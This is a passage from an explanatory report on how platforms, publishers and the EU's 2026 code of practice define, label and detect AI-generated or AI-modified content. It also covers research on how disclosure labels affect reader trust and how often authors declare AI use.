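| algorithmicallyEnhanced | Usually exempt editing | The EU test also considers style and intent |
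| humanEdits | Outside the marking rule | A deceptive edit by hand has the same code as a harmless one |

The EU's optional icons make a similar split between fully AI-generated and partially AI-modified content. According to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), the "fully" icon is also for content without human editorial control. The IPTC codes don't record whether humans had editorial control.

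The second row causes the most trouble because IPTC's code for AI editing covers some uses of generative tools that the EU exempts from marking, such as colourising an old photograph, blurring a witness's face or translating a column. A detector that reported every file with that code as "AI-generated or manipulated" would flag work that the European Commission chose to exempt.

Detectors could avoid this by reading the action as well as the code. Google's software for version 2.4 includes a separate action for translation, with fields for the source and target languages. A detector could then report that AI had translated the column from Polish, which would be more informative than a notice that AI had manipulated it. The EU code already asks signatories to include additional information from the metadata in their detection results, but those results can only be as accurate as the entry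 the translation tool wrote.

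## What platforms and publishers ask authors to declare

Metadata codes depend on choices that software makers have already made, but many platforms and publishers ask the author. Their rules are terms of business, so a company can refuse a book or take down a video without going to court, and it can change the rules at any time. The game store Steam and the scientific publisher Springer Nature both changed theirs in 2026. Some companies ask who wrote the first version, and others ask what an audience would believe, which part of the work AI made, or what the tool did.

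### Amazon: who wrote the first version

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), has distinguished AI-generated from AI-assisted books since September 2023, according to Cader's *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (2023). Under KDP's *Content Guidelines*, text is AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if the author made "substantial edits" afterwards. Text is AI-assisted if the author wrote it herself and used AI to find ideas or to edit, refine or check it.

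Authors must declare AI-generated material to Amazon, including cover and interior images, whenever they publish a new book or republish an edited one. They don't have to declare AI-assisted work. Amazon's guidelines don't mention any notice for readers.

Suppose the journalist collects her health columns into a Kindle book, and one passage reads, "Many people find they can't sleep when it's hot. A cool shower before bed can help." If she wrote a clumsy version and a chatbot tightened it, the passage is AI-assisted and she need not declare it. If the chatbot wrote the clumsy version and she tightened it, the passage is AI-generated and she must declare it, even though the printed words are the same.

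The result is odd because the AI chose the final wording in the first case and the journalist chose it in the second. American copyright law comes closer to the opposite result, since it protects wording that a person chose, whether the person or the AI wrote the first draft.

An honest author can usually apply Amazon's test, because she remembers whether she started from her own draft. An author who generates a book must still declare it after rewording it. But Amazon sets no limit on how far AI may "refine" a human draft. An author who has a chatbot rewrite every sentence of her 60,000-word manuscript could still call the book AI-assisted, although in the EU the chatbot's provider would probably have to mark the new text. The guidelines also don't cover drafts that pass back and forth between author and chatbot. If she writes three sentences, has the chatbot expand them into a page and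 then cuts the page in half, it is unclear who created the final text.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, starts from the same idea but certifies human work. Authors can put its "Human Authored" mark on books they wrote themselves, even if they used AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling and grammar. The author whose manuscript the chatbot rewrote would not have to disclose that to Amazon, but she could hardly claim the mark.

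In 2026, the volunteers who run the English-language Wikipedia went further and barred contributors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for basic copy-editing of their own text and for translation. Unlike Amazon's rules, the ban covers rewriting.

### YouTube and TikTok: whether it looks real

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI use that generates photorealistic content or "meaningfully" alters it. Examples include making a real person appear to say something they didn't say, altering footage of a real place, and showing a tornado approaching a city when none did. Creators don't have to disclose edits that are mainly aesthetic and could not mislead viewers about what happened, which YouTube counts as minor. Exempt uses include beauty filters, sharpening, captions, sound repair and cloning one's own voice for a dub.

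YouTube also exempts "production assistance", which includes using AI to create an outline, title, thumbnail or script. The journalist could read to the camera a script on sleeping in hot weather written entirely by a chatbot without disclosing it, but she would have to declare the same script if she put it in a Kindle book. YouTube would require a disclosure only if the pictures or sound were misleading, for example if she illustrated her own script with an AI-generated scene of a hospital ward full of heatstroke patients.

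YouTube treats some similar uses of AI differently. Creators don't have to disclose an AI-generated backdrop that makes a parked car seem to be moving, but they do have to disclose AI footage of a surfer in Maui in a travel promotion. AI invents scenery in both cases, but the travel promotion probably needs a disclosure because its viewers want to know what the place looks like.

YouTube makes an exception to its realism test for music. Creators must disclose AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video, even though a song does not depict an event that could be false. Here YouTube is telling listeners who or what made the work, which is closer to Amazon's concern.

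An earlier version of YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* covered realistic content made or altered with any editing tool. The current version covers only realistic content made or altered with AI. A creator who splices an interview by hand so that the guest seems to give a different answer therefore no longer has to disclose the edit under this rule, though YouTube's other rules on deception may still apply.

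TikTok has kept the broader approach. Its Community Guidelines require a label on realistic-looking scenes or people that are AI-generated or "significantly edited", according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). Significant editing includes cutting phrases to change their meaning, recombining clips and changing the speed, with or without AI. The clause still covered "AI or editing" in September 2026, according to *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* from ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms.

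TikTok needs to consider an edit's effect as well as its type, because the same kind of edit can be harmless or misleading. Creators don't have to label a clip cropped to fit the screen, but they must label one cropped in a way that changes what someone said. Adding or removing a person requires a label only if the change is misleading. Creators must also label an AI copy of a real person's voice, but not a generic computer voice. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies* lists deciding where to draw the disclosure line among the difficulties the company faced.

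TikTok bans AI or heavily edited content that shows a public figure endorsing a product they never endorsed, or that imitates a real news source, even if the content is labelled. The EU's rule on deep fakes would normally require only a label for such content, though other laws might forbid it.

Neither platform's test covers writing. TikTok defines AI-generated content as images, video or audio, so users don't have to disclose that a chatbot wrote a caption. Chinese law requires platforms to ask users whether a post includes any AI-generated content at all.

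### Steam: whether players will come across it

Valve, which runs Steam, requires developers to complete a form about their game before release. Valve's *Content Survey* describes the older test, which covered any art, code or sound "created with the help of AI tools" during development. Under that wording, a programmer who accepted a few lines from a coding assistant had to report it.

Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that developers no longer have to disclose AI-powered tools such as code helpers. The new wording, quoted in Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use*, focuses on AI used to create content that "ships with your game and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound and narrative. Developers must also disclose AI-generated marketing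 material. A developer could therefore use AI to write half of a game's code without disclosing it, but would have to disclose a single AI-generated poster in the game.

It is less clear what must be declared when AI contributes early and people make the final version. If an artist asks an AI system for twenty sketches of a temple and then paints her own, Amazon would treat the painting as AI-assisted. On Steam, she has to decide whether she used AI "in creating" the painting. A remake of the game *Tomb Raider* had an AI disclosure on its Steam page although, according to the commentary *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI*, all of its final content was "human-crafted". The writer was confused because Valve's new form did not seem to require the disclosure. A studio that is unsure may prefer to disclose too much, since players are likely to be angrier if they discover undisclosed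 AI later.

Valve has a separate category for content that AI generates during play, such as a character's unscripted replies. Developers must explain what safeguards stop the system from producing illegal material. Valve does not currently accept games that generate adult sexual content live.

### Music: which part AI made

Music companies ask about AI use in each part of a song. DistroKid, which delivers independent artists' songs to streaming services, asks for a credit when AI generated the vocals, an instrumental track, the lyrics or the composition, but not when an artist used AI to correct pitch, mix or master a recording.

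Spotify began testing AI credits in April 2026 and shows them beside the names of the lyricist, vocalist, instrumentalist or producer. Its technical guidance limits them to roles that were "fully AI-generated", so they may not cover a singer who sang the verses and used AI for the chorus. In March, Apple Music set a different threshold for its tags, which cover AI that generated a "material portion" of a recording or its lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*. That singer's recording would probably need Apple's tag.

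Record companies send this information to streaming services in a format maintained by DDEX, the music industry's standards body. DDEX says the format currently indicates the amount of AI at "a very simple level". The possible values are none, partly and all. In *Referensi XML*, the documentation of the distributor LabelGrid, "partly" covers both an artist who had only light help from AI and one who used AI to make part of the recording. The format can also give a value for each contributor, so a service can report an AI vocalist and a human guitarist on the same track.

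In July 2026 the main record-industry bodies announced a simpler voluntary scheme that labels whole tracks "AI-Generated" or "AI-Assisted". IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines a recording as AI-Generated if generative AI made all or the "primary portion" of its creative elements, and as AI-Assisted if people performed the lead vocal and primary instruments but AI made some of the expressive elements. *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Program to Distinguish Generative AI*, a release from WIN, the independent labels' network, adds that an AI lead vocal or key instrumental is enough to make a track AI-Generated.

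Authors on Amazon don't have to declare AI-assisted work, but a band is supposed to label an AI-Assisted recording. The industry labels don't cover lyrics or composition, while the credits do. The table applies both the labels and the credits to five songs.

| How the song was made | AI credits | Industry label |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote the lyrics, and people composed, sang and played | Lyricist | None, because lyrics are not covered |
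| People wrote and played it, and AI sang the lead vocal | Vocalist | AI-Generated |
| People sang and played, and AI added background strings | Instrumentalist | AI-Assisted |
| A user typed one prompt | Every role AI filled | AI-Generated |
| A band used AI to correct pitch and master the recording | None | Probably none |

Credits describe the second song better, because listeners learn that AI sang it but did not write it. The industry label is quicker to understand, but it groups a human songwriter who used an AI voice with someone who typed a prompt.

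Some distributors refuse AI-generated tracks instead of labelling them. MusicHub does not accept recordings with an AI-generated main vocal or mostly AI-generated musical content. Like Amazon, it still counts AI-generated parts as AI-generated after they have been edited. It accepts AI for mixing, mastering and sound enhancement.

### Scholarly publishers: what the tool did

Springer Nature used to tell authors, in an earlier version of its policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that they did not need to declare "AI assisted copy editing". The exemption covered grammar, spelling, punctuation, tone and style but not autonomous content creation, and it was still in place on 30 March 2026, according to *Springer AI Guidelines*, a summary by the editing company Enago.

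By August the publisher had a new framework, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), which sorts uses of AI by risk rather than by type of tool. Green uses help with expression or organisation and add no new intellectual content. For amber uses, which may influence interpretation, authors must verify the results and be able to show that a person made the judgements. Red uses are forbidden.

| Level | Examples |
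|---|---|
| Green | Polishing the language, suggesting a structure, removing duplicate data |
| Amber | Extensive copy-editing, drafting explanatory summaries, recommending statistical tests |
| Red | Inventing data or citations, presenting AI-generated conclusions as human, delegating peer review |

The framework does not define where polishing becomes extensive copy-editing, but this doesn't affect whether authors declare their use of AI. The framework only recommends disclosure for green uses, but the publisher's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* now states that AI copy-editing "should be declared" as well. If the Polish doctor writes a paper in awkward English and a chatbot smooths it, she should mention this in a declaration at the end. How heavily the chatbot edited the paper affects how carefully she must check the result.

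Disclosure can change the level. Using a language model to generate a paper's core reasoning "without disclosure" is a red use, which implies that some authors could do the same openly and stay within the rules.

Another, much stricter part of the guidance calls for authors to declare the tool's version, the dates of use, the prompts and the extent of AI's contribution. These details would help an editor reconstruct how the author used AI. But a scientist who consulted a chatbot daily for six months might have more text in her prompts than in her paper, and few authors are likely to have kept all their prompts.

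Springer Nature applies a looser rule to itself than to authors. Some of its journals and books use in-house AI tools to draft key points, glossaries and plain-language summaries, which the author or an editor then edits and checks. The publisher promises to declare AI use only when it is substantive and goes beyond this accessory content. Readers could therefore find a note that AI corrected the doctor's grammar but none that AI drafted the summary above her paper.

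The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations are a common reference for medical journals, added a section on AI in publishing in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). According to Journal Metrics, the section bars authors from listing AI as an author and requires them to disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the work itself when they submit. STM, an association of scholarly publishers, instead recommends that each publisher decide which uses to permit and which to require authors to declare, and that journals encourage authors to declare in ambiguous cases (STM, 2025). Two journals that follow STM's advice could therefore give the doctor different answers about the same edit.

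### How companies check

Most of these rules depend on the author's honesty. Companies have more chance of catching an undeclared picture or recording than an undeclared paragraph.

| Company | What decides whether to declare | Help that needs no declaration | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon KDP | Whether AI created the first version | Editing, checking, brainstorming | Software and reviewers; may ask for more information |
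| YouTube | Whether AI content looks real | Scripts, filters, repairs | Detection, metadata, records of its own AI tools |
| TikTok | Whether generated or heavily edited content looks real | Small edits, artistic styles | Detection, metadata, watermarks |
| Valve | Whether players will come across AI content | Coding and efficiency tools | Compares the form with the game before release |
| Spotify | Which role AI filled completely | Partial help with a role | Credits are optional |
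| Springer Nature | Whether the author used AI | Almost nothing | Editors and research-integrity procedures |

Amazon can reject or remove a book, and the author can appeal. Its guidelines don't explain how a reviewer would establish that a chatbot wrote the first draft of a chapter. Software couldn't detect how the journalist made her passage about hot nights, because the text would be the same either way, so Amazon could enforce the rule only if she admitted that a chatbot had drafted it or had left other evidence.

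YouTube may automatically label a video if its own AI tools made the content, if the file contains C2PA metadata, or if its systems detect AI. Creators can usually reverse a mistaken detection, but not a label based on the metadata, YouTube's own tools or a manual review. As with Meta's label on photographers' pictures, this could affect people who made only small edits. A creator who used a generative tool to repair a few damaged frames might get a label she can't remove, even though video repair is on the exempt list. YouTube doesn't specify whether it separates small edits from large ones when it reads the metadata.

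YouTube may remove videos from creators who consistently fail to disclose, or suspend them from its revenue-sharing programme. It also promises that disclosure won't reduce a video's audience or earnings, which takes away one reason to hide AI use. TikTok staff may remove, restrict or label an unlabelled video, depending on the harm it could cause. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), TikTok announced an invisible watermark that only it can read, as a backup in case metadata is lost.

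Valve's staff can see that a game contains a poster but not how somebody made it. Journal editors have a similar problem with manuscripts, and peer reviewers who suspect undeclared AI text can do little to check. Springer Nature warns reviewers that some detection services keep uploaded manuscripts and train on them, which would breach confidentiality.

### How often authors declare

Only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors who submitted manuscripts to JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed using AI, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog summary of two research letters. The summary describes these figures as probably too low. At the JAMA Network journals, the most common declared use was correcting or refining language, at 68%.

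That last figure shows how much a declaration rate depends on the rule. Springer Nature's old exemption covered the same kind of language help, so an author who followed it would have declared nothing, while the same author at a JAMA journal would be counted as declaring AI use. A low rate at a journal with a broad exemption may reflect authors following the rule as much as authors hiding their AI use.

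In music, declarations can be roughly compared with detections. The streaming service Deezer uses detection software instead of waiting for artists to declare. The software flags about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide, and IFPI reports that such tracks made up 44% of new deliveries in April 2026. Together the figures imply about 170,000 new tracks a day. Spotify reports receiving tens of thousands of the credits daily.

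The two numbers are further apart than they look because Spotify counts a credit for each role, so a song that AI wrote, sang, played and produced could have four. If Spotify received 40,000 credits a day and each AI song had four, they would cover only 10,000 songs. Spotify and Deezer receive much of the same music, so many AI tracks are probably arriving on Spotify without a credit. Some credits are missing because the artist's distributor doesn't yet offer a way to declare AI use, not because the artist is hiding it. Spotify warns that a missing credit doesn't mean an artist didn't use AI.

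TikTok's figure is much larger. By November 2025 the company had helped to label more than 1.3 billion videos, but it doesn't separate the labels that creators added from those TikTok added after detecting AI or reading metadata.

Spotify no longer relies on artists' declarations alone in the cases it thinks are clearest. Since September 2026 it has put an "AI Persona" badge on artist profiles that appear to show a photorealistic person who doesn't exist. Artists can declare this themselves, but Spotify's staff also review profiles that reach a certain audience size. Artists can appeal, and listeners can see whether the artist or Spotify made the decision. The badge is about the artist's public identity rather than how the music is made, so a human singer who uses AI for every instrument doesn't get one.

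Artists have a reason not to volunteer for the badge. Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its recommendations by default, so an artist who declares an invented singer loses most of the new listeners that Spotify might have sent. Spotify has said that it will not down-rank tracks when artists disclose in the credits how they made them.

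## Two-level labels and how readers understand them

Amazon does not require authors to disclose that a book is "AI-assisted." For just under three months, the EU's draft code of practice used the same term for content that needed a label. The experts who wrote the code wanted one label for content made entirely by AI and another for content made by people and AI together. They dropped this scheme in March 2026, and a weaker version returned in June as optional icons.

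### The December 2025 definitions

The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* would have required publishers that signed it to sort everything they had to label into two categories and show the category on the icon. Content was "fully AI-generated" if an AI system had produced it "fully and autonomously", with no authentic human material, such as an article or image made from a prompt. Content was "AI-assisted" if both humans and AI had contributed to it. Pictures and recordings counted as AI-assisted if the AI's part affected their meaning, factual accuracy, emotional tone or anything else that might falsely seem authentic. Text on matters of public interest counted if the AI had a substantial impact on the content.

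The draft's examples of AI-assisted content included pictures from which AI had removed an object, recordings in which it had replaced a voice, and human-written text that it had rewritten or summarised. Even removing background noise counted if it made an interviewee seem to be somewhere else, and adjusting colours counted if it changed the meaning, for example by altering skin tone.

Under the draft, AI-assisted text still needed a label. Although "AI-assisted" sounded mild, the term covered only changes serious enough to require disclosure. Using AI to correct commas did not count, because it had no substantial impact on the text, though it would count as AI assistance in everyday speech and on Amazon.

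The AI-assisted category was also very wide. It covered both a 900-word column with a 60-word AI summary and a column that a chatbot wrote and a reporter extended by one sentence. Adding that sentence wouldn't have let a publisher avoid labeling the column, but it would have let the publisher use a milder label.

The experts described the two levels as a way to show readers "different degrees of deceitful content". As with Meta's labels, the amount of AI in a picture is a poor guide to how deceitful it is. For example, a real crowd photo with a minister's face added would have received the milder label.

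### Why the scheme went

The experts published their second draft on 5 March 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the distinction between the two categories had been "completely removed". The Commission explained the changes in general terms, saying that the new text was simpler, gave signatories more flexibility and made compliance less of a burden.

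The chairs of the drafting groups gave a more legal reason in their introduction to the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), saying they had made anything that went beyond the AI Act's obligations voluntary. They didn't name the two categories, but the explanation applies to them because the Act doesn't require a publisher to distinguish between them. It requires disclosure that content "has been artificially generated or manipulated", and a notice that doesn't specify which would satisfy that wording.

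The law firm Cooley welcomed the removal in *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published*, because classifying every item would have been a significant ongoing burden. *What Counts as AI-Generated?* offers a less charitable reading, that the Commission tried and failed to define the system's most important boundary, then left the decision to the companies it was meant to regulate.

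That criticism is partly right. The definitions would have been hard to apply because the draft didn't explain how much impact counted as "substantial". But the experts had already said in December that the Commission's separate guidelines would settle the scope of the duty, so the code was never meant to set the boundary. The guidelines came out in July and included the examples of exempt and non-exempt editing that companies had lacked in March. They help a newspaper decide whether to label an article, but not how to tell readers what the AI did.

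The machine-readable record also lost detail. In December, the metadata was to include the type of operation the AI had performed, such as prompting, editing or generation. From March, signatories only had to record whether the content was AI-generated or manipulated. A publisher that wanted to describe the AI's role on a label would therefore have less information in the file to use.

### The icons of June 2026

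The final code gives publishers three free icons, which read "AI generated", "AI modified" and just "AI". Publishers may design their own labels, but the acronym must be the main element. The code encourages but does not require them to show whether AI generated or modified the content, and to say what it changed, such as a face.

PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* reproduces the Commission's advice on choosing between the icons. "AI generated" is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control, apart from prompting. "AI modified" is for existing human-made content that AI has altered. The plain icon is for content in which AI was involved, or for publishers that add their own wording.

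The table shows how the December categories and the June icons apply to versions of the health column, assuming that nobody has reviewed the text and that the photo edit would mislead readers.

| What AI did | December 2025 draft | June 2026 icon |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar | No label | No label |
| Rewrote two paragraphs | AI-assisted | AI modified |
| Wrote the 60-word summary | AI-assisted | Probably AI generated, on the summary alone |
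| Removed the passer-by | AI-assisted | AI modified |
| Wrote the whole column from a prompt | Fully AI-generated | AI generated |
| Wrote most of the column, and the journalist added two paragraphs | AI-assisted | Plain AI icon, or AI generated on the chatbot's part |

The last row shows a gap between the two worded icons. The column has human-created elements, so it isn't fully AI-generated, but the person modified the AI's text rather than the other way around. Many people now write this way, and the plain icon gives readers the least information about it.

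The label uses "modified" instead of bringing back "assisted". "Modified" is closer to the Act's "manipulated" and doesn't imply that a person did most of the work. But readers who recognise the letters "AI" may not know the English word beside them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS offers the icons in Slovenian, and notes that labelling is mandatory but using these particular icons is voluntary.

Signatories can also join a task force that will look for common ways to describe the type of AI involvement and is meant to develop a second layer that readers could open for details. The March draft gave the removal of an object as an example of such a detail, so some of the detail from December may eventually reach readers who open it.

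### The tests behind the icons

The European Commission had the icons tested with people in several member states. According to the annex to the final code, the tests covered how authentic the content seemed and whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icon. People noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants also said the wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous. The Commission used these results to justify two worded icons.

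The annex doesn't give the sample size or figures for the improvement, and it doesn't describe the questions. The European Commission promised to publish the findings and methodology, but apparently had not done so by early December 2026. Until it does, the tests are reasonable evidence that a word works better than an acronym alone. They are weaker evidence that readers understand the difference between "generated" and "modified", because people can find a label clear and still overestimate how much the AI did.

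### What readers think AI did

Research on label wording suggests that such overestimates are common. In a 2024 study, Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by AI. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that the labels reduced trust even in true headlines and in those written by people, because participants took the label to mean that AI had written the whole text. A newspaper that labels an article "AI-generated" because of one AI paragraph may therefore mislead readers about the rest. This supports a milder label for partial use, provided that readers respond to it differently.

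An experiment by Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, came close to testing this. They had ChatGPT produce two versions of each of six politics and lifestyle articles from mainstream news organisations: a light version with very small changes, and a heavy version written as a new article from the source. Forty people read articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one, and the notices matched the amount of AI work. For example, one single-line notice disclosed that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", and another that it had "largely generated" the article.

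Trust scores didn't differ much with how much the AI had done. But heavy AI use often went with more checking of sources and fewer subscriptions, so readers weren't indifferent to it.

The length of the notice mattered more. Trust scores and subscription rates fell only with the detailed notices, which listed the steps where AI had helped, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Articles with a one-line notice scored about the same as articles with none. Yet around two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed notice, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to open the details.

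The study had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small drop in trust from one-line notices. Its finding on detail still complicates the EU's planned second layer, because readers who open that layer to learn what AI did may trust the article less as a result, even if an editor checked every line.

Showing the division of work accurately is also difficult. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) collected 69 ideas from ten designers and built four: a text notice, a timeline organised by who did the work, a timeline organised by task, and a chatbot that readers could question. They tested these on 32 people, with articles written mainly by a person or mainly by AI. The text notice was the least effective at conveying how the person and the AI had worked together, and the chatbot gave the most depth.

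The timelines gave readers different impressions of the same facts. The timeline organised by role made AI's part seem larger in articles that were mostly human. The one organised by task drew readers' attention to human involvement in articles that were mostly AI. A publisher free to choose the design could therefore make a chatbot's article look more human without stating anything false. Abdallah El Ali, a co-author of both studies, helped draft the code and argued for labels that show the nuances of collaboration, according to the Dutch research institute CWI. His results suggest that the task force would have to standardise the design as well as the vocabulary.

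### Labels on true stories

A label could also make readers doubt accurate content. The study with the best sample, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), surveyed 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

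The labelled article scored 0.163 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. That is roughly equivalent to one reader in six rating it a point lower and the rest not changing their ratings. The label also made people less interested in the policy, but it didn't change their support for it or their general worry about misinformation.

The researchers did the fieldwork in mid-2024, when 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. People who first read a short explanation of the technology reacted less to the label. The penalty may therefore have shrunk as AI has become familiar, though reading one paragraph about AI is very different from using chatbots for two years. Other experiments had found no significant effect on credibility or quality. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because those experiments relied on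 volunteers instead of random samples.

Lim and Schmälzle found a small but significant drop in how people assessed health-prevention messages when they knew the source was AI. A drop of that size would matter more for some articles than others. If a label makes a few older readers doubt correct advice to drink more water in a heatwave, it does harm, but the same doubt about an invented cure would be useful.

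Labels on AI images can make readers doubt true claims and believe false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* points out that an earlier experiment tested only misleading AI images, so it couldn't show how labels affect honest ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study that covered both. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, but they also made participants more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Participants seem to have treated the presence or absence of a label as evidence of whether a claim was true.

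The final code states that labels are meant to inform people only about AI's role, not about trustworthiness. Readers can hardly be expected to know that, and for text, the EU's own exemption gives them some reason to treat labels as a sign of trustworthiness anyway. A publisher that has competently reviewed an article and taken responsibility for it doesn't need to label it, so an honest label on a news article in the EU usually means that nobody has done both. Trusting the article less is a sensible response. This reasoning doesn't apply to deep fakes, which need a label however carefully an editor has checked them.

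The absence of a label is harder to interpret. Suppose that 40 of every 100 articles on a group of websites contain AI text and only 10 of those carry a label. Of the 90 unlabelled articles, 30 contain AI text, so a reader who assumes that unlabelled articles are human work is wrong a third of the time. Some of those 30 may lawfully go unlabelled because an editor reviewed them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme that commented on the first draft, warned about this assumption and proposed something closer to a quality label, detailing how AI was used and what safeguards were in place. It cited research in which certification labels increased trust. The detailed notices that Prajod and colleagues tested contained much of the same information but reduced trust, perhaps because a certificate suggests that an outsider has checked, while a newspaper's notice is only its own assurance.

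### What honesty costs the author

Labels affect what readers think of the person who used AI as well as the content. In 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, reports that Schilke and Reimann attributed the drop to disclosure making the work seem less legitimate. Trust fell even among participants who already suspected AI use, so an author may still lose trust by confirming what readers have guessed.

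The same study describes similar results elsewhere. When 565 people rated identical paintings, they gave lower marks for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning to those presented as AI-generated. Before chatbots existed, news readers already preferred articles labelled human-written to identical ones labelled computer-written.

One finding from this research suggests that distrust of AI-written content depends on readers believing that some items are AI-written and others are not. Partial labelling creates that belief. If every article on a site carried the same notice, or none did, readers would have no labelled and unlabelled articles to compare.

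An individual author has an incentive not to declare AI help. Suppose the Polish doctor writes a paper in awkward English, has a chatbot correct the language and sends it to a journal that asks authors to declare such help. If her readers react like the participants in these experiments, she loses some of their trust by declaring it, while a colleague who had AI write whole sections and didn't declare it loses nothing unless somebody finds out. The low declaration rates at medical journals are what one would expect if authors had noticed this, although broad exemptions and forgetfulness could also explain them.

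According to Schilke and Reimann's evidence, compulsory disclosure doesn't remove the penalty. It could still make the penalty fairer if authorities caught most people who hid their use of AI, but they mostly can't do that for plain text, which seldom keeps a detectable mark.

A second label level changes the incentive to mislabel but doesn't remove it. If readers treat "AI modified" and "AI generated" alike, they judge a journalist who had AI rewrite two paragraphs as harshly as a website that published a chatbot's article unread, so she has good reason to declare nothing. If readers are kinder to "AI modified", the website has a reason to have someone retouch a few sentences and use the milder icon. The Commission's advice doesn't clearly allow that for text that began as AI output, but readers can't tell from the icon how the text began.

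Explaining why AI was used can soften readers' reactions a little. *Unspectacular Feed* also summarises work by Li and Lu, who found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost or gave only a disclaimer. Even then, they trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs. This evidence suggests that a newspaper with a good reason for using AI benefits from stating it, but would do better commercially with a photograph.

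The EU exemption for reviewed text gives publishers another way to avoid the penalty. A newspaper that expects to lose subscribers over a label can have a competent editor check the column instead, which benefits readers. But it can also falsely claim that an editor checked it. According to Kusters and colleagues, most people surveyed in six countries wanted disclosure when journalists used AI with some human oversight. The law therefore lets newspapers withhold information that many readers want and would probably hold against them.

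## Measuring how much of a text came from AI

An authority that suspects a newspaper of leaving off an AI label usually has only the printed article. Pasted text carries no metadata, and the newspaper may not have kept the draft. If authorities could measure AI's share from the words alone, they could enforce a threshold such as "substantial" against publishers who declare nothing. Current tools are fairly good at identifying text that AI wrote outright, but much less reliable on text that a person wrote and AI edited, where the threshold matters most.

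### How common mixed writing is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied rather than write something new. The study used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. By June 2025, writing accounted for about 40% of work-related messages.

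That figure overstates ordinary editing because it includes translations, summaries, and requests for criticism that may lead to no changes. But it suggests that much of what people do with AI when writing falls near the disputed line.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning some segments looked AI-written and others human-written. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI.

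Several of the researchers work at Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. They tested it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost no journalist could have used a chatbot, and it flagged five. At that rate, only about 170 of the 17,000 or so flagged articles would be mistakes. But because the older articles were written without AI, the test doesn't show how Pangram treats a column in which AI has corrected the grammar.

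A comparison with GPTZero, another commercial detector, suggests that mixed text is harder to classify. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles Pangram classed as human-written, but on only 78.4% of those Pangram classed as AI-generated. The researchers attribute the gap to the tools' different treatment of mixed text. In May 2026 the team re-scored all the articles with a newer version of Pangram, according to AI News Audit (2025), the project's website.

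Estimates for the wider web differ partly because they count different things. In a July 2026 web crawl, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were "primarily" AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite sampled 55,400 articles and that the share has stayed near half since early 2025.

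Graphite used three detectors and needed a different definition of "primarily" for each. With Copyleaks, an article counted if the AI proportion was larger than the human one. With GPTZero, a verdict of "mixed" was enough. GPTZero classed only 6.4% of the articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9%.

Those percentages look low if most requests for help with writing involve existing text. People may mostly use AI to edit emails and other documents that they never publish, or detectors may class much AI-edited text as either human or AI-generated. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) supports the second explanation. It found that a detector flagged only 40% of the medical papers whose authors had acknowledged using a language model. In the other 60%, the authors may have used AI only to tidy the language.

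### How a detector scores a text

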